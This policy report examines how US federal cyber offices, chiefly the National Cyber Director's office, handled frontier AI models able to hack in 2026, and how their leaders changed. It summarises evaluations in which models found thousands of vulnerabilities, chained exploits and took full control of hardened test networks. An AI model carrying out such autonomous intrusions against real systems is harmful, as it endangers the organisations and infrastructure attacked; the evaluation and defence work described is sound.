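# The capacity of US federal cyber leadership to respond to AI models that can hack

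## The federal cyber offices and the AI models they must respond to

Several federal offices share the work of cybersecurity, and a small one in the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), is meant to coordinate the others. In 2026 they had to respond to frontier models (the most capable AI models of the time) that posed a new kind of threat because they could find software flaws, turn them into working attacks and move through a network with little human help. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April, brought the problem to the White House. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, helped lead the administration's response, though some officials doubted that he had the expertise. President Trump replaced him in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The acting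 director is now Kirsten Davies, a former security executive at several large companies who became the Defense Department's chief information officer in December 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, an exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it. Finding vulnerabilities used to require experts, who were scarce, so many flaws went unnoticed for years. Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company's model Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers in a few weeks, nearly all without human steering. It said these included some in every major operating system and web browser.

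One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine. The maintainers of all three had issued patches by the time Anthropic published.

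Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find software flaws and write exploits for them. A model that only found flaws would mostly help the people who maintain software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic's own researchers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), calls the model's ability to write exploits one of the primary reasons for holding it back from general release. In internal testing, the researchers were most concerned that it could carry an attack from the first flaw to the end.

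So Anthropic restricted access to the model. It gave the model to a group of large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and then to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other developers to reach the same level before long. It planned to delay general release until it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. By October 6 it had moved to three tiers of access for qualified security professionals, covering a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

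Anthropic was describing its own product, and Frazier (2026) acknowledges in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that some security experts dismissed the alarm as premature, so an outside test is important. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one the same month. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network built for practice attacks). The attack had 32 steps, from first look to full takeover, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged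 16 steps and never finished.

The Last Ones range had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, which simulated industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result does not show whether it could attack the equipment itself.

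### Where capability stood in December 2026

AISI repeatedly underestimated how fast the cyber ability of frontier models was growing. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the figure to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the shorter estimate by a wide margin, and that a newer version of Mythos later completed every cyber range AISI had at the time, leaving the institute in need of harder ones.

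AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the protections: single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection software on the machines. The company's office, management and research systems were in separate parts of the network. Most importantly, AISI planted no route for the attacker to find and tried not to leave one by accident, whereas earlier ranges had a solution that their designers knew about.

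Each model started with a network connection but no login credentials, and AISI gave it no guidance beyond its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run lost to an unrelated technical fault.

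The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

Luck cannot explain results this consistent. A model that succeeded three times in four would complete 12 runs out of 12 only about 3% of the time. But all the runs were on one network, and so they establish that the models can reliably beat Zero Energy, which is a narrower claim than that they can beat any hardened network. Several conditions also made the range easier than a real target:

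- AISI tested versions of the models without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the public versions.
- Nobody was watching. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.
- One family of built-in Windows protections was off because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent patches.

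Other test conditions may have led the results to understate what the models can do. The network was small and had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that real organizations accumulate, and the NCSC thinks it may have been more secure than many live company networks. The models also worked alone, and directions from a human expert, a larger budget or better supporting software might have improved the results. AISI regards its figures as a minimum.

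Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, tried GPT-6 Astra on tasks that involve real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" class. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the easy, medium and hard challenges, so the jump between the two models is large here too. The labels evidently match only loosely what a model finds difficult, since Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Astra never failed a completed run of Zero Energy, but it failed most of Irregular's medium and hard tasks, which is a good reason not to read the British result as mastery of the whole field.

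In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But according to Help Net Security, he also considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He advised organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

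AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, trail the best models by four to six months. Haigh expects them to match the Astra models' cyber ability during 2027. If these estimates are right, a company that restricts its model gives defenders only months of extra time, and governments have to do their part of the work within that period.

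### Who does what in federal cyber policy

In April 2026 Anthropic, a private company, decided who could use Mythos Preview. It briefed parts of the government, and the Treasury Department reportedly asked for access, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*. At least seven federal offices are responsible for using such briefings to protect hospitals, banks and water systems.

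The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is part of the Executive Office of the President, and its director is by law the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. The office turns national strategy into plans, reviews agencies' planned cybersecurity spending and prepares the government's response to major attacks. It had about 85 employees in 2026. It runs no networks and has no role in coordinating offensive or intelligence operations.

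The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for decisions on security. Its staff, which includes a senior director for cyber, prepares those decisions under the national security adviser. In *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work*, Costello and Montgomery (2021) expected national cyber strategy to keep flowing through the adviser, while the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) advised on it and then carried it out. The division of work between the NSC staff and ONCD has never been clear. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a think tank, wrote that by August 2025 the NSC's cyber team was concentrating on offensive strategy, which left ONCD more room to lead on everything else.

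The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembles the president's budget and oversees information security policy for civilian agencies. ONCD can tell an agency that it spends too little on security, but OMB has far more influence over the amount the president requests from Congress.

Outside the White House, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does most of the day-to-day defensive work. Part of the Department of Homeland Security, it protects the networks of civilian agencies and helps the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power, water, banking, transport and telecommunications systems, most of which are privately owned. Dark Reading's *President Trump to Nominate Former RNC Official as National Cyber Director* explains that CISA handles operations and deals directly with agencies, while ONCD works on government-wide strategy. Normally CISA would have taken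 a leading part in working out how utilities could use a model like Mythos Preview for defense.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers intelligence from foreign communications and electronic signals and secures the government's classified systems, so it has long employed people who both break into networks and defend them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gave the NSA's director the task of deciding which AI models are powerful enough at hacking to need special handling.

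The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models, including for dangerous abilities. Leading developers have agreed to let it examine their models. It does not defend networks or direct responses to attacks.

For each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, one federal department works with CISA and the sector's companies. The Treasury has that role for financial services, so it had its own reason to worry about a model that could find flaws in the software banks run on.

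### How Congress came to create ONCD

In 1997, a presidential commission recommended a top-level White House office for cyber and infrastructure protection, and President Clinton appointed a national coordinator the following year. The job then went through several titles and reporting lines, according to The Cipher Brief's *RIP Cyber Coordinator*. Accounts differ on when the post of cybersecurity coordinator began. Frazier and CyberScoop's *Bolton eliminates White House cybersecurity coordinator position* date it to George W. Bush's presidency. *RIP Cyber Coordinator* traces its beginnings to Bush but dates the full position to 2009, when Barack Obama brought in Howard Schmidt to fill it.

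From then on the coordinator led a single team on the NSC staff that dealt with both defense and offense. This gave the coordinator a fairly strong position inside the government, but the post had no basis in law. A president or national security adviser could abolish it at will, and John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, did so in May 2018. The official reason was that coordination was already a core capability of the NSC staff, so a separate post was unnecessary. The Cipher Brief replied that a smaller White House staff works only when the Cabinet works smoothly, and that without a coordinator, whichever department the president listened to would tend to get its way. It also predicted that some president would reverse the decision.

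A 2018 defense law set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan panel, to develop a national strategy against major cyberattacks. The commission proposed a national cyber director in 2020, and that July three of its commissioners argued for the position before a House committee in *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act* (Langevin, Gallagher and Spaulding, 2020). Congress eventually created the position in the annual defense authorization act, which became law in January 2021, and the Senate confirmed the first director that June, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

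Costello and Montgomery, who had worked for the commission, thought people overestimated Bolton's part in prompting the law. They thought the underlying problem was that every president had been free to fill the post, shrink it or leave it empty, and Congress wanted something permanent.

Congress's main contribution was to make the director's post much harder to abolish, but the director's influence would still depend on having the president's confidence. Under the statute, as GovInfo publishes it, the director is confirmed by the Senate, serves at the pleasure of the president, and works under the president's direction and control. Costello and Montgomery concluded that the law did not give the director enough power to be effective. Congress had deliberately left much to the president, because it seldom tells presidents how to use their advisers. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the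 Role and Oversight* reviews the director's long list of duties and finds only the advising and coordinating that most presidential aides do. The new office also had a narrower remit than the old coordinator, who had dealt with offense as well.

### The five parts of capacity

Capacity here means what an office needs in order to act. Arguments about the federal response often go wrong because one person uses the word to mean headcount and another uses it to mean legal power, so it helps to separate capacity into five components.

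Expertise is the technical knowledge to judge a claim and choose a response. An official who hears that a model "broke into a hardened network" needs an adviser who will ask whether anyone was defending it. Staff means enough people to carry out the response. Authority is the legal power to make others act, or at least to impose consequences for refusing. Access covers the models and the information about them, including the flaws they find. Trust is the willingness of companies and other agencies to share what they know and to follow advice they could ignore. It can disappear quickly. When Mythos Preview came out, the administration was in court with Anthropic over its decision to label the company a supply chain risk, and Axios found that several people would not discuss the model because of the case.

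The components can partly stand in for one another. A director whom the president trusts may get results without much formal power, since agency heads will assume that the president is behind the request. But the other components cannot fully make up for a lack of formal power, as ONCD's early years show. Its first two directors were Chris Inglis, a former Solarium commissioner, and Harry Coker, a former executive director of the NSA, so the office hardly lacked expertise. It also had staff, a seat in the relevant discussions and working relations with industry. Even so, FDD recounts, federal agencies refused to align their budgets and priorities with ONCD's directions. Weak formal power may not be the only reason. ONCD was also in turf battles with the NSC, which suggest that trust was thin in places.

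## Whether the National Cyber Director had the expertise for the task

In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Politico reported complaints about Sean Cairncross from four current US officials and five industry representatives who were working with him on the government's response. They thought he was the wrong person to lead it, and feared that he was moving too slowly and lacked the expertise for such a technical problem. The White House replaced him in November, and officials there cited his weak cyber credentials. Senators had publicly questioned those credentials before confirming him. The dispute is also about how much any coordinator of cyber policy needs to know and how much the coordinator can rely on other people's expertise.

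### What officials and companies told Politico

When the report appeared, Cairncross was leading the drafting of an executive order on AI security, and the White House was considering whether to make companies submit advanced models for federal vetting before release. He had called a long series of meetings with executives, security experts and officials. Nobody accused him of ignoring the problem. The complaints were about how he handled it:

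- One official said that he had wasted a great deal of time, and that neither industry nor other agencies had received his work well. Four people told Politico that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, had raised the speed of the government's response with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.
- Before some meetings his office sent companies a list of questions that some recipients found unclear and poorly informed about AI and federal cyber policy. One of them was "What is the most effective role for the government?"
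- Two industry representatives said that he gave a short introduction at some meetings and then left his chief of staff, Lara Smith, to run them. Smith had worked with him before but, like him, had no background in technology or cyber policy. Two officials described the same habit on calls between agencies, where they thought his presence would have speeded things up.
- Three officials said that his office tried to push the executive order through before several agencies were comfortable with the wording. Parts of the draft raised privacy or legal problems, and the agencies resisted so strongly that the office in effect had to start again.
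- One current and two former officials said that he had about three dozen staff, compared with nearly 100 under President Biden, and that only a few of them worked on policy.

One of the officials said Cairncross and his office were "a little bit over their head". More than 30 House members from both parties wrote to Cairncross to urge him to act on the AI-powered attacks they expected.

White House spokesperson Liz Huston defended the director, saying he was doing excellent work and cooperating closely with senior officials and American companies, including on the security problems AI was creating. An unnamed White House official answered the point about staff by saying the administration was making government more efficient. ONCD did not respond. JPMorgan's spokesperson thanked the administration for its leadership, which does not contradict the story about Dimon, since a bank can publicly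 thank a government it has complained to privately.

Politico reported that both supporters and critics called Cairncross smart and personable and said he had become the White House's main voice on cyber policy. Several critics conceded that cuts elsewhere had put him in a difficult position, because neither CISA nor the NSC staff could give him the help a director would normally expect.

### How far the evidence goes

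Every critic in the report was anonymous. Nine people shared the general worry, but each specific incident rests on the accounts of two or three people, and Politico did not identify the officials' agencies. Some may have worked for departments that wanted the lead themselves. Treasury is the obvious candidate. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, by June Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Two of the officials knew what Dimon had told Bessent, which suggests but does not prove that at least one of them was close to Treasury. Officials whose agencies had fought the draft order also had a motive for blaming the office that wrote it.

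The charge that Cairncross was slow is the hardest to assess, because it depends on what the critic wanted. Bessent favored a more forceful response to the new models, but an official who thought early regulation was a mistake might have called the same pace careful. The same critics also accused Cairncross of rushing the order. Both charges can be true, since a hasty draft that other agencies reject sets the work back by weeks, but neither is strong evidence about his technical knowledge. Treasury, the main rival for the lead, did not have a better claim to it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued in June that Treasury understood threats to banks but lacked the expertise to direct a government-wide response to AI.

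The complaint about vague questions also needs qualifying. That month, Politico (2026) separately reported that the White House had sent some technology and security firms a list of questions covering technical matters as well as policy. Either different companies received different lists, or the recipients who complained mainly remembered the worst questions.

The delegated meetings are the best supported of the specific incidents. Industry representatives and officials described the same behavior at different meetings, and the two groups had little reason to share an agenda.

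On June 2, Frazier repeated the charge that Cairncross lacked expertise, but he took it from Politico, so his article is not independent evidence for it. His own additions came mostly from the public record. He found that Cairncross had no work experience or education close to cybersecurity or computer science. He also noted that Cairncross's reported resistance to a stronger order was hard to reconcile with his written answers to senators, which promised a robust exchange of information between government and companies.

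Other outlets did publish new testimony. In June, Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) cited multiple people who said that morale at ONCD had fallen significantly, partly because government and industry had misgivings about how the office was handling AI. Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump* reports that in November four people familiar with Cairncross's time in office gave Politico a similar account, and that people around him felt his work on the executive order had exposed gaps in his understanding of cybersecurity. The number of reports gives them some weight, but less than it suggests, because the same few people may have talked to more than one reporter.

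His own proposals and speeches leave a milder impression. In May he suggested putting a center for evaluating new AI models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Lawfare said the location made sense because the intelligence agencies know both cybersecurity and AI well. At the Black Hat security conference in August, he said the aim was to get the technology to defenders as quickly and widely as possible without turning the order into regulation (CyberScoop, 2026). In September he told another conference that the United States and its allies were "buying time" for their systems to become more secure, according to CyberScoop. That fairly describes what restricted access can achieve, but he could have said it after a good briefing, so it doesn't settle how much he understood.

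### The case Cairncross made for himself in 2025

Cairncross is a lawyer who spent much of his career in Republican politics. He was chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee during the 2016 election, then a deputy assistant to President Trump and senior adviser to the White House chief of staff. Dark Reading reports that he ran the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a federal foreign aid agency, from 2019 to 2020. He had some contact with security policy through representing the chief of staff on National Security Council committees, according to Townhall's *Why Trump's U.S. National Cyber Director Is Stepping Down* (2026).

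The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee questioned him on June 5, 2025. When Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about his experience, he agreed that he had no technical background in cyber. The Record's *Trump's national cyber director nominee grilled about his resume, proposed spending cuts* (2025) reports that he instead cited his experience from the "user side" and as a manager. He said foreign states had attacked organizations he ran, and he had worked with the FBI and the intelligence agencies to stop and monitor the attacks. He also said he had overseen thousands of people and billions of dollars by surrounding himself with smart people, putting them in the right jobs and taking their advice.

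Having led an organization that was hacked is the weaker qualification. It teaches an executive how disruptive an attack is and what kind of help the government gives, but it does little to help them judge whether a model's success on a test network would carry over to a real one. The management argument is more serious, and Cairncross had a clear idea of the job. He told the committee that ONCD should lead in coordinating cyber policy across the government. He wanted to use its power to work with the Office of Management and Budget on agencies' spending, and to make sure that somebody monitored and enforced the results, according to MeriTalk.

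Several cybersecurity leaders in government and industry supported Cairncross, including Chris Inglis, the first national cyber director. Inglis's support counts for more than most because he had held the job and had the technical career that Cairncross lacked. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, was less worried about Cairncross's résumé than about the administration's proposed cuts to CISA, which she said would leave him "holding the bag" after a major attack. The Senate confirmed him by a wide margin, and he took office that August. CyberScoop reported at the time that he had far less cybersecurity experience than many other federal cyber leaders, but that there were also reasons for optimism, including a proposed budget that kept ONCD's funding roughly level.

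### What expertise did for Inglis and Coker

Inglis and his successor, Harry Coker, had both spent decades on digital security in the intelligence agencies. Coker had worked at the NSA and had also been a career naval officer and a senior CIA executive. He led ONCD from December 2023 to January 2025. Kemba Walden was acting director between their terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump to Nominate Sean Cairncross as Next National Cyber Director* (2025).

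Yet both men at times struggled to influence the White House, where President Biden tended to rely on the strong cyber team on his NSC staff. Cairncross knew much less about the subject but had more influence. A former national security official told Politico that "tier one White House priorities go through the ONCD" because Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, trusted him so much. According to another current official and two former ones, he got the AI assignment because Wiles and the president trusted him and because he had a reputation as a skilled political operator.

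The comparison is weak evidence that trust matters more than expertise, because it covers only three directors and two presidents, and the directors differed in their circumstances as well as their personal qualities. Trump had cut the NSC staff heavily, and the few who still worked on cyber policy seem to have taken little part in the executive order. Cairncross therefore faced much less competition inside the White House than Inglis and Coker had. An expert director with an equally weak NSC might have gained influence too.

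### The argument for a technical director

The officials who wanted someone more qualified did not set out their reasoning in full, but it can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. The director has to choose between conflicting advice, because agencies, companies and White House advisers want different things and each of them can produce an expert.
2. With AI models that can hack, the right choice often depends on technical facts, such as whether a test network had defenders or how soon freely downloadable models will catch up with restricted ones.
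3. A director who does not understand those facts cannot tell strong advice from weak advice, and will tend to follow whoever is most senior or most insistent.
4. Models improve so quickly that the director has no time to learn the subject on the job.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The fourth has some support in Cairncross's record, since he spent much of his first year learning the subject and preparing a short national cyber strategy, which appeared in March 2026, the month before Mythos Preview.

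Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Cabinet secretaries regularly decide matters outside their training by questioning several advisers and pressing them on the points where their answers differ. A non-technical director can do the same if the advisers are good and the director is in the room when they disagree. The reports that Cairncross left meetings early are therefore more damaging than his résumé. Smith was no better placed than he was to judge what the companies said. The broad question about the role of government was reasonable, but it let each company give whatever answer suited it.

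It is also somewhat unclear what kind of expertise the critics wanted. Inglis and Coker both left office before a model like Mythos Preview existed, so they too would have had a lot to learn in April 2026, though from a much better starting point. The only faults that Politico described in the draft order were privacy and legal ones. Knowing how exploits work would not have prevented these faults, though a lawyer who knew the agencies well might have.

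### The argument for a trusted director

The case on the other side starts from the weakness of the office:

1. ONCD has little power to command other agencies, so its director gets results mainly by persuading people.
2. Agency heads are more likely to cooperate with a director who seems to speak for the president.
3. A director can hire people with technical knowledge, but cannot hire the president's trust.
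4. So the president should choose someone he trusts and let that person recruit the experts.

Costello and Montgomery made the first point when the office was new. Frazier accepts the diagnosis but draws a different lesson, that Congress should give the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy so that the director's influence depends less on personal relationships. His model is the US trade representative, whose powers Congress and successive presidents built up from the 1960s onward. In the meantime, if Cairncross's lack of technical experience was limiting the value of his advice, Frazier wanted the president to spend more on the office so it could recruit people to fill the gap, which is close to what the trust argument requires.

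The argument's weak point is its third step, and both halves of that step failed in 2026. Trust was less reliable than the argument assumes. In May the president called off the signing of the executive order hours before the ceremony, and Frazier notes that neither Cairncross nor Bessent knew in advance. Wiles, the chief of staff, trusted Cairncross, but that evidently did not guarantee that the president would consult him. Her trust no longer helped him after she left, because her successor, Stephen Miller, wanted a different director.

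### Whether ONCD hired the experts

The other half of the third step is that a director can hire people with the expertise he lacks. This is easier to check, because some information about ONCD's staffing is public. Reporters have given three very different figures for the office's size.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100 | People on the staff under President Biden | Politico |
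| 85 | Full-time employees that President Trump's budget provides for | Frazier |
| About three dozen | People on Cairncross's team in May 2026 | One current and two former officials, in Politico |

The figures can all be right. The first and third are headcounts from different times, while the second is a planned number, which can include vacant posts. Frazier treats the 85 as the number of people at the office, but a budget request doesn't show how many posts were filled. White House offices also often borrow staff from other agencies, and some of the figures may include them while others don't.

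If the office had 85 posts and about 36 people, more than half of the posts were empty. The figure of 36 comes from three anonymous people, two of whom had already left government, so it may be quite inaccurate. But the White House official who responded to it defended a smaller staff instead of giving a higher count, and *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026) cites several other news reports that the office had shrunk. It is fairly safe to conclude that the office shrank, though how much is uncertain.

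The official's remark about efficiency suggests that the office is small by choice. A shortage of money is probably not the reason, since the president's budget would cut the office by $3 million but keep all 85 positions. Several people told Politico that Cairncross's own management choices had made his problems worse.

Cairncross was also losing staff. Alexandra Seymour, one of the office's most senior policy officials, was about to leave in May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026). Thomas Lind, the head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October. Axios thought his exit would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. Two such departures within weeks are a serious loss for an office with only a handful of policy staff, and Nextgov/FCW heard that others were considering leaving. At least one significant hire arrived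 in June, when CISA's infrastructure security chief moved to ONCD. The move helped Cairncross but took an experienced official from an agency that was already short of staff.

None of this refutes the case for a generalist director, because that case depends on the director having both trust and expert staff. Cairncross had the trust for a time, but not enough of the experts he had told senators he would rely on. The staffing figures and departures are stronger evidence that he managed the office poorly than that he was unfit to learn the subject, though his critics usually did not separate the two criticisms.

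### How Cairncross lost the job

On November 19, 2026, after a week of outages at Microsoft, several banks and the air traffic control system, news broke that Cairncross was leaving. At first, two people said that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving early so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. Within hours, a different account appeared. *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) reports that two White House officials said Miller had pushed him out, one of them saying it was because he "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job". A person familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that the president supported the firing for the same reason.

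A person close to Cairncross insisted that he had resigned, and pointed out that the president had nominated him and the Senate had confirmed him. Both versions may be partly true, since an official who learns that the chief of staff has found a replacement can still choose to resign. Trump's comment the next day fits a firing better. He told reporters that he had not thought Cairncross was "good enough" (Combs, 2026, *Trump didn't think fired US cyber director Sean Cairncross was 'good enough'*).

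The president did not say what Cairncross was not good enough at. The more specific explanation, that he lacked the credentials, comes from unnamed officials, though several reporters heard it. His credentials cannot explain the timing, because they were the same in November 2026 as when Trump chose him in February 2025. Huston had also praised his work in May and defended him again in June. Since his selection, the work had become harder and the chief of staff had changed, and the reporting more directly supports the second explanation. A White House official quoted in RedState's *Resigned or Fired?* (2026) said that finding a new director was one of Miller's first tasks, and another official dated the search to the start of Miller's first week. A person familiar with the matter thought that the outages had proved Miller right, but they do not seem to have prompted the search.

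Cairncross said he was proud of what he had done. Besides the strategy and the June order, his record included a program that gave Texas water utilities free cybersecurity services after a series of attacks around the country, according to Outlook India.

### Davies and Clayton

Kirsten Davies, Cairncross's chosen successor, has the kind of experience he did not. She was chief information security officer, the executive in charge of defending a company's systems, at Estée Lauder and then Unilever, and before that was group chief security officer at Barclays Africa. She also held cybersecurity jobs at Hewlett Packard and Siemens (Matishak, 2026, *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*). Such jobs require deciding which flaws to fix first and whether a vendor's claims are true, which is close to the judgment Cairncross's critics said he lacked.

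Her record in government is short, and much of it concerns purchasing. As the Pentagon's chief information officer, she completed software agreements worth $9.7 billion with Dell and nearly $7 billion with Oracle to consolidate the department's buying. She also suspended a requirement, due to take effect on November 10, that outside assessors check defense contractors' cybersecurity, and ordered a review of the whole program. MeriTalk considered the suspension one of her most consequential security decisions. Its effect on contractors' security depends on what replaces those checks after the review. Her listed achievements at the Pentagon do not include work on frontier models, and running technology for one department, even the largest, is different from persuading many departments to follow a common plan.

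The White House published a long list of endorsements, which Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026) reprinted. Nearly all came from members of the administration, including one of Davies's staff at the Pentagon, so they are better evidence of her standing with colleagues than of her ability. That standing is of some use in a job that depends on persuasion. She also publicly thanked Miller for his confidence in her. A former CISA official told Sabin that Davies was trusted at the Pentagon and could speak well about cybersecurity, which the official thought the administration had done badly during the outages.

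Davies was acting director for only four days. The White House appointed her on November 19, but Trump then decided to nominate her for the permanent post, and federal rules do not let her serve as acting director while the Senate considers her. On November 23, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became acting national cyber director, and Davies became a senior adviser to the office. Trump sent her nomination to the Senate on November 30, according to Asianet Newsable's *President Trump Sends 10 New Nominations to Senate Amid Cyber Shakeup*.

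Clayton now heads the intelligence community's coordinating office, chairs the White House task force on AI (the Super Intelligence Force) and runs ONCD. The first job is demanding by itself, since the office had about 2,000 employees at the start of Trump's second term and little more than half as many by July 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A White House official explained the choice to MeriTalk by saying that Clayton, as chair of the task force, had already worked closely on cybersecurity with ONCD, the NSA, the Treasury and others. This presents Clayton as a well-connected coordinator, much as Cairncross's supporters had presented Cairncross. Clayton does have an expert, Davies, working beside him, so for now ONCD has roughly the arrangement that Cairncross described to the Senate in 2025.

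One former official told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with no cyber leadership team. Another thought the change could give Clayton more influence over cyber policy. A senior administration official replied that Clayton's existing work overlapped with the job and that he intended to stay only until the Senate confirmed Davies.

Davies's confirmation may take a while. On December 1 the White House urged Republican senators to confirm the president's nominees before the current Congress ends on January 3. *White House Tells Senate GOP It's "Now Or Never" To Confirm Trump* (Richman, 2026) reported 120 nominations under consideration. Republicans have sped up confirmations by voting on nominees in large groups, and the Senate has already approved Davies once, for her Pentagon post. But her nomination reached the Senate less than five weeks before the deadline. If the vote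 is delayed until January, she will need Democratic support.

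## Who decides in the White House

If the Senate confirms Davies, she will run an office that mostly advises others on their decisions. The best-documented example is Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Cairncross's office led the drafting, but agencies rejected its first version, a former White House adviser talked the president out of signing a later version, and the final text gave the main tasks to other departments. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under a separate law.

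### The first drafts

The White House's early ideas were stricter than its later drafts, which were voluntary for companies. Some officials wanted to require companies to give the government early access to new models, and others wanted to make a review before release a condition of federal contracts, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Görgen (2026) writes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, reportedly played down his comments inside the administration.

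The work was not much more orderly after agencies forced Cairncross's office to abandon its first draft. One official quoted in Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross* (2026) said the drafters were "flinging things at the wall" until somebody senior complained to the West Wing and got the text changed.

One likely reason is that Trump's 2025 cuts had left the National Security Council (NSC) with only a handful of people working on cyber policy. NSC staff would normally circulate a draft like this and settle the agencies' objections before the president saw it. Without their help, ONCD had to both write the text and handle the objections. This is awkward because an agency that dislikes a draft wants to complain to someone other than its author.

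The cuts also weakened the NSC, an old rival of ONCD. An expert quoted in the R Street Institute's *Stakeholders identify challenges facing Cairncross as top White House cyber official* had been confident that friction between the two would ease under Cairncross. It apparently did, but by May 2026 Cairncross had a new rival at the Treasury.

### Bessent and Cairncross

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent got involved early because of the banks. In April he and Jerome Powell, then the chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos Preview, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

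Bessent soon became impatient with Cairncross. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) cites several officials and other people who said Bessent thought the response was too slow to protect banks and critical infrastructure. They also disagreed about who was responsible for which parts of the work.

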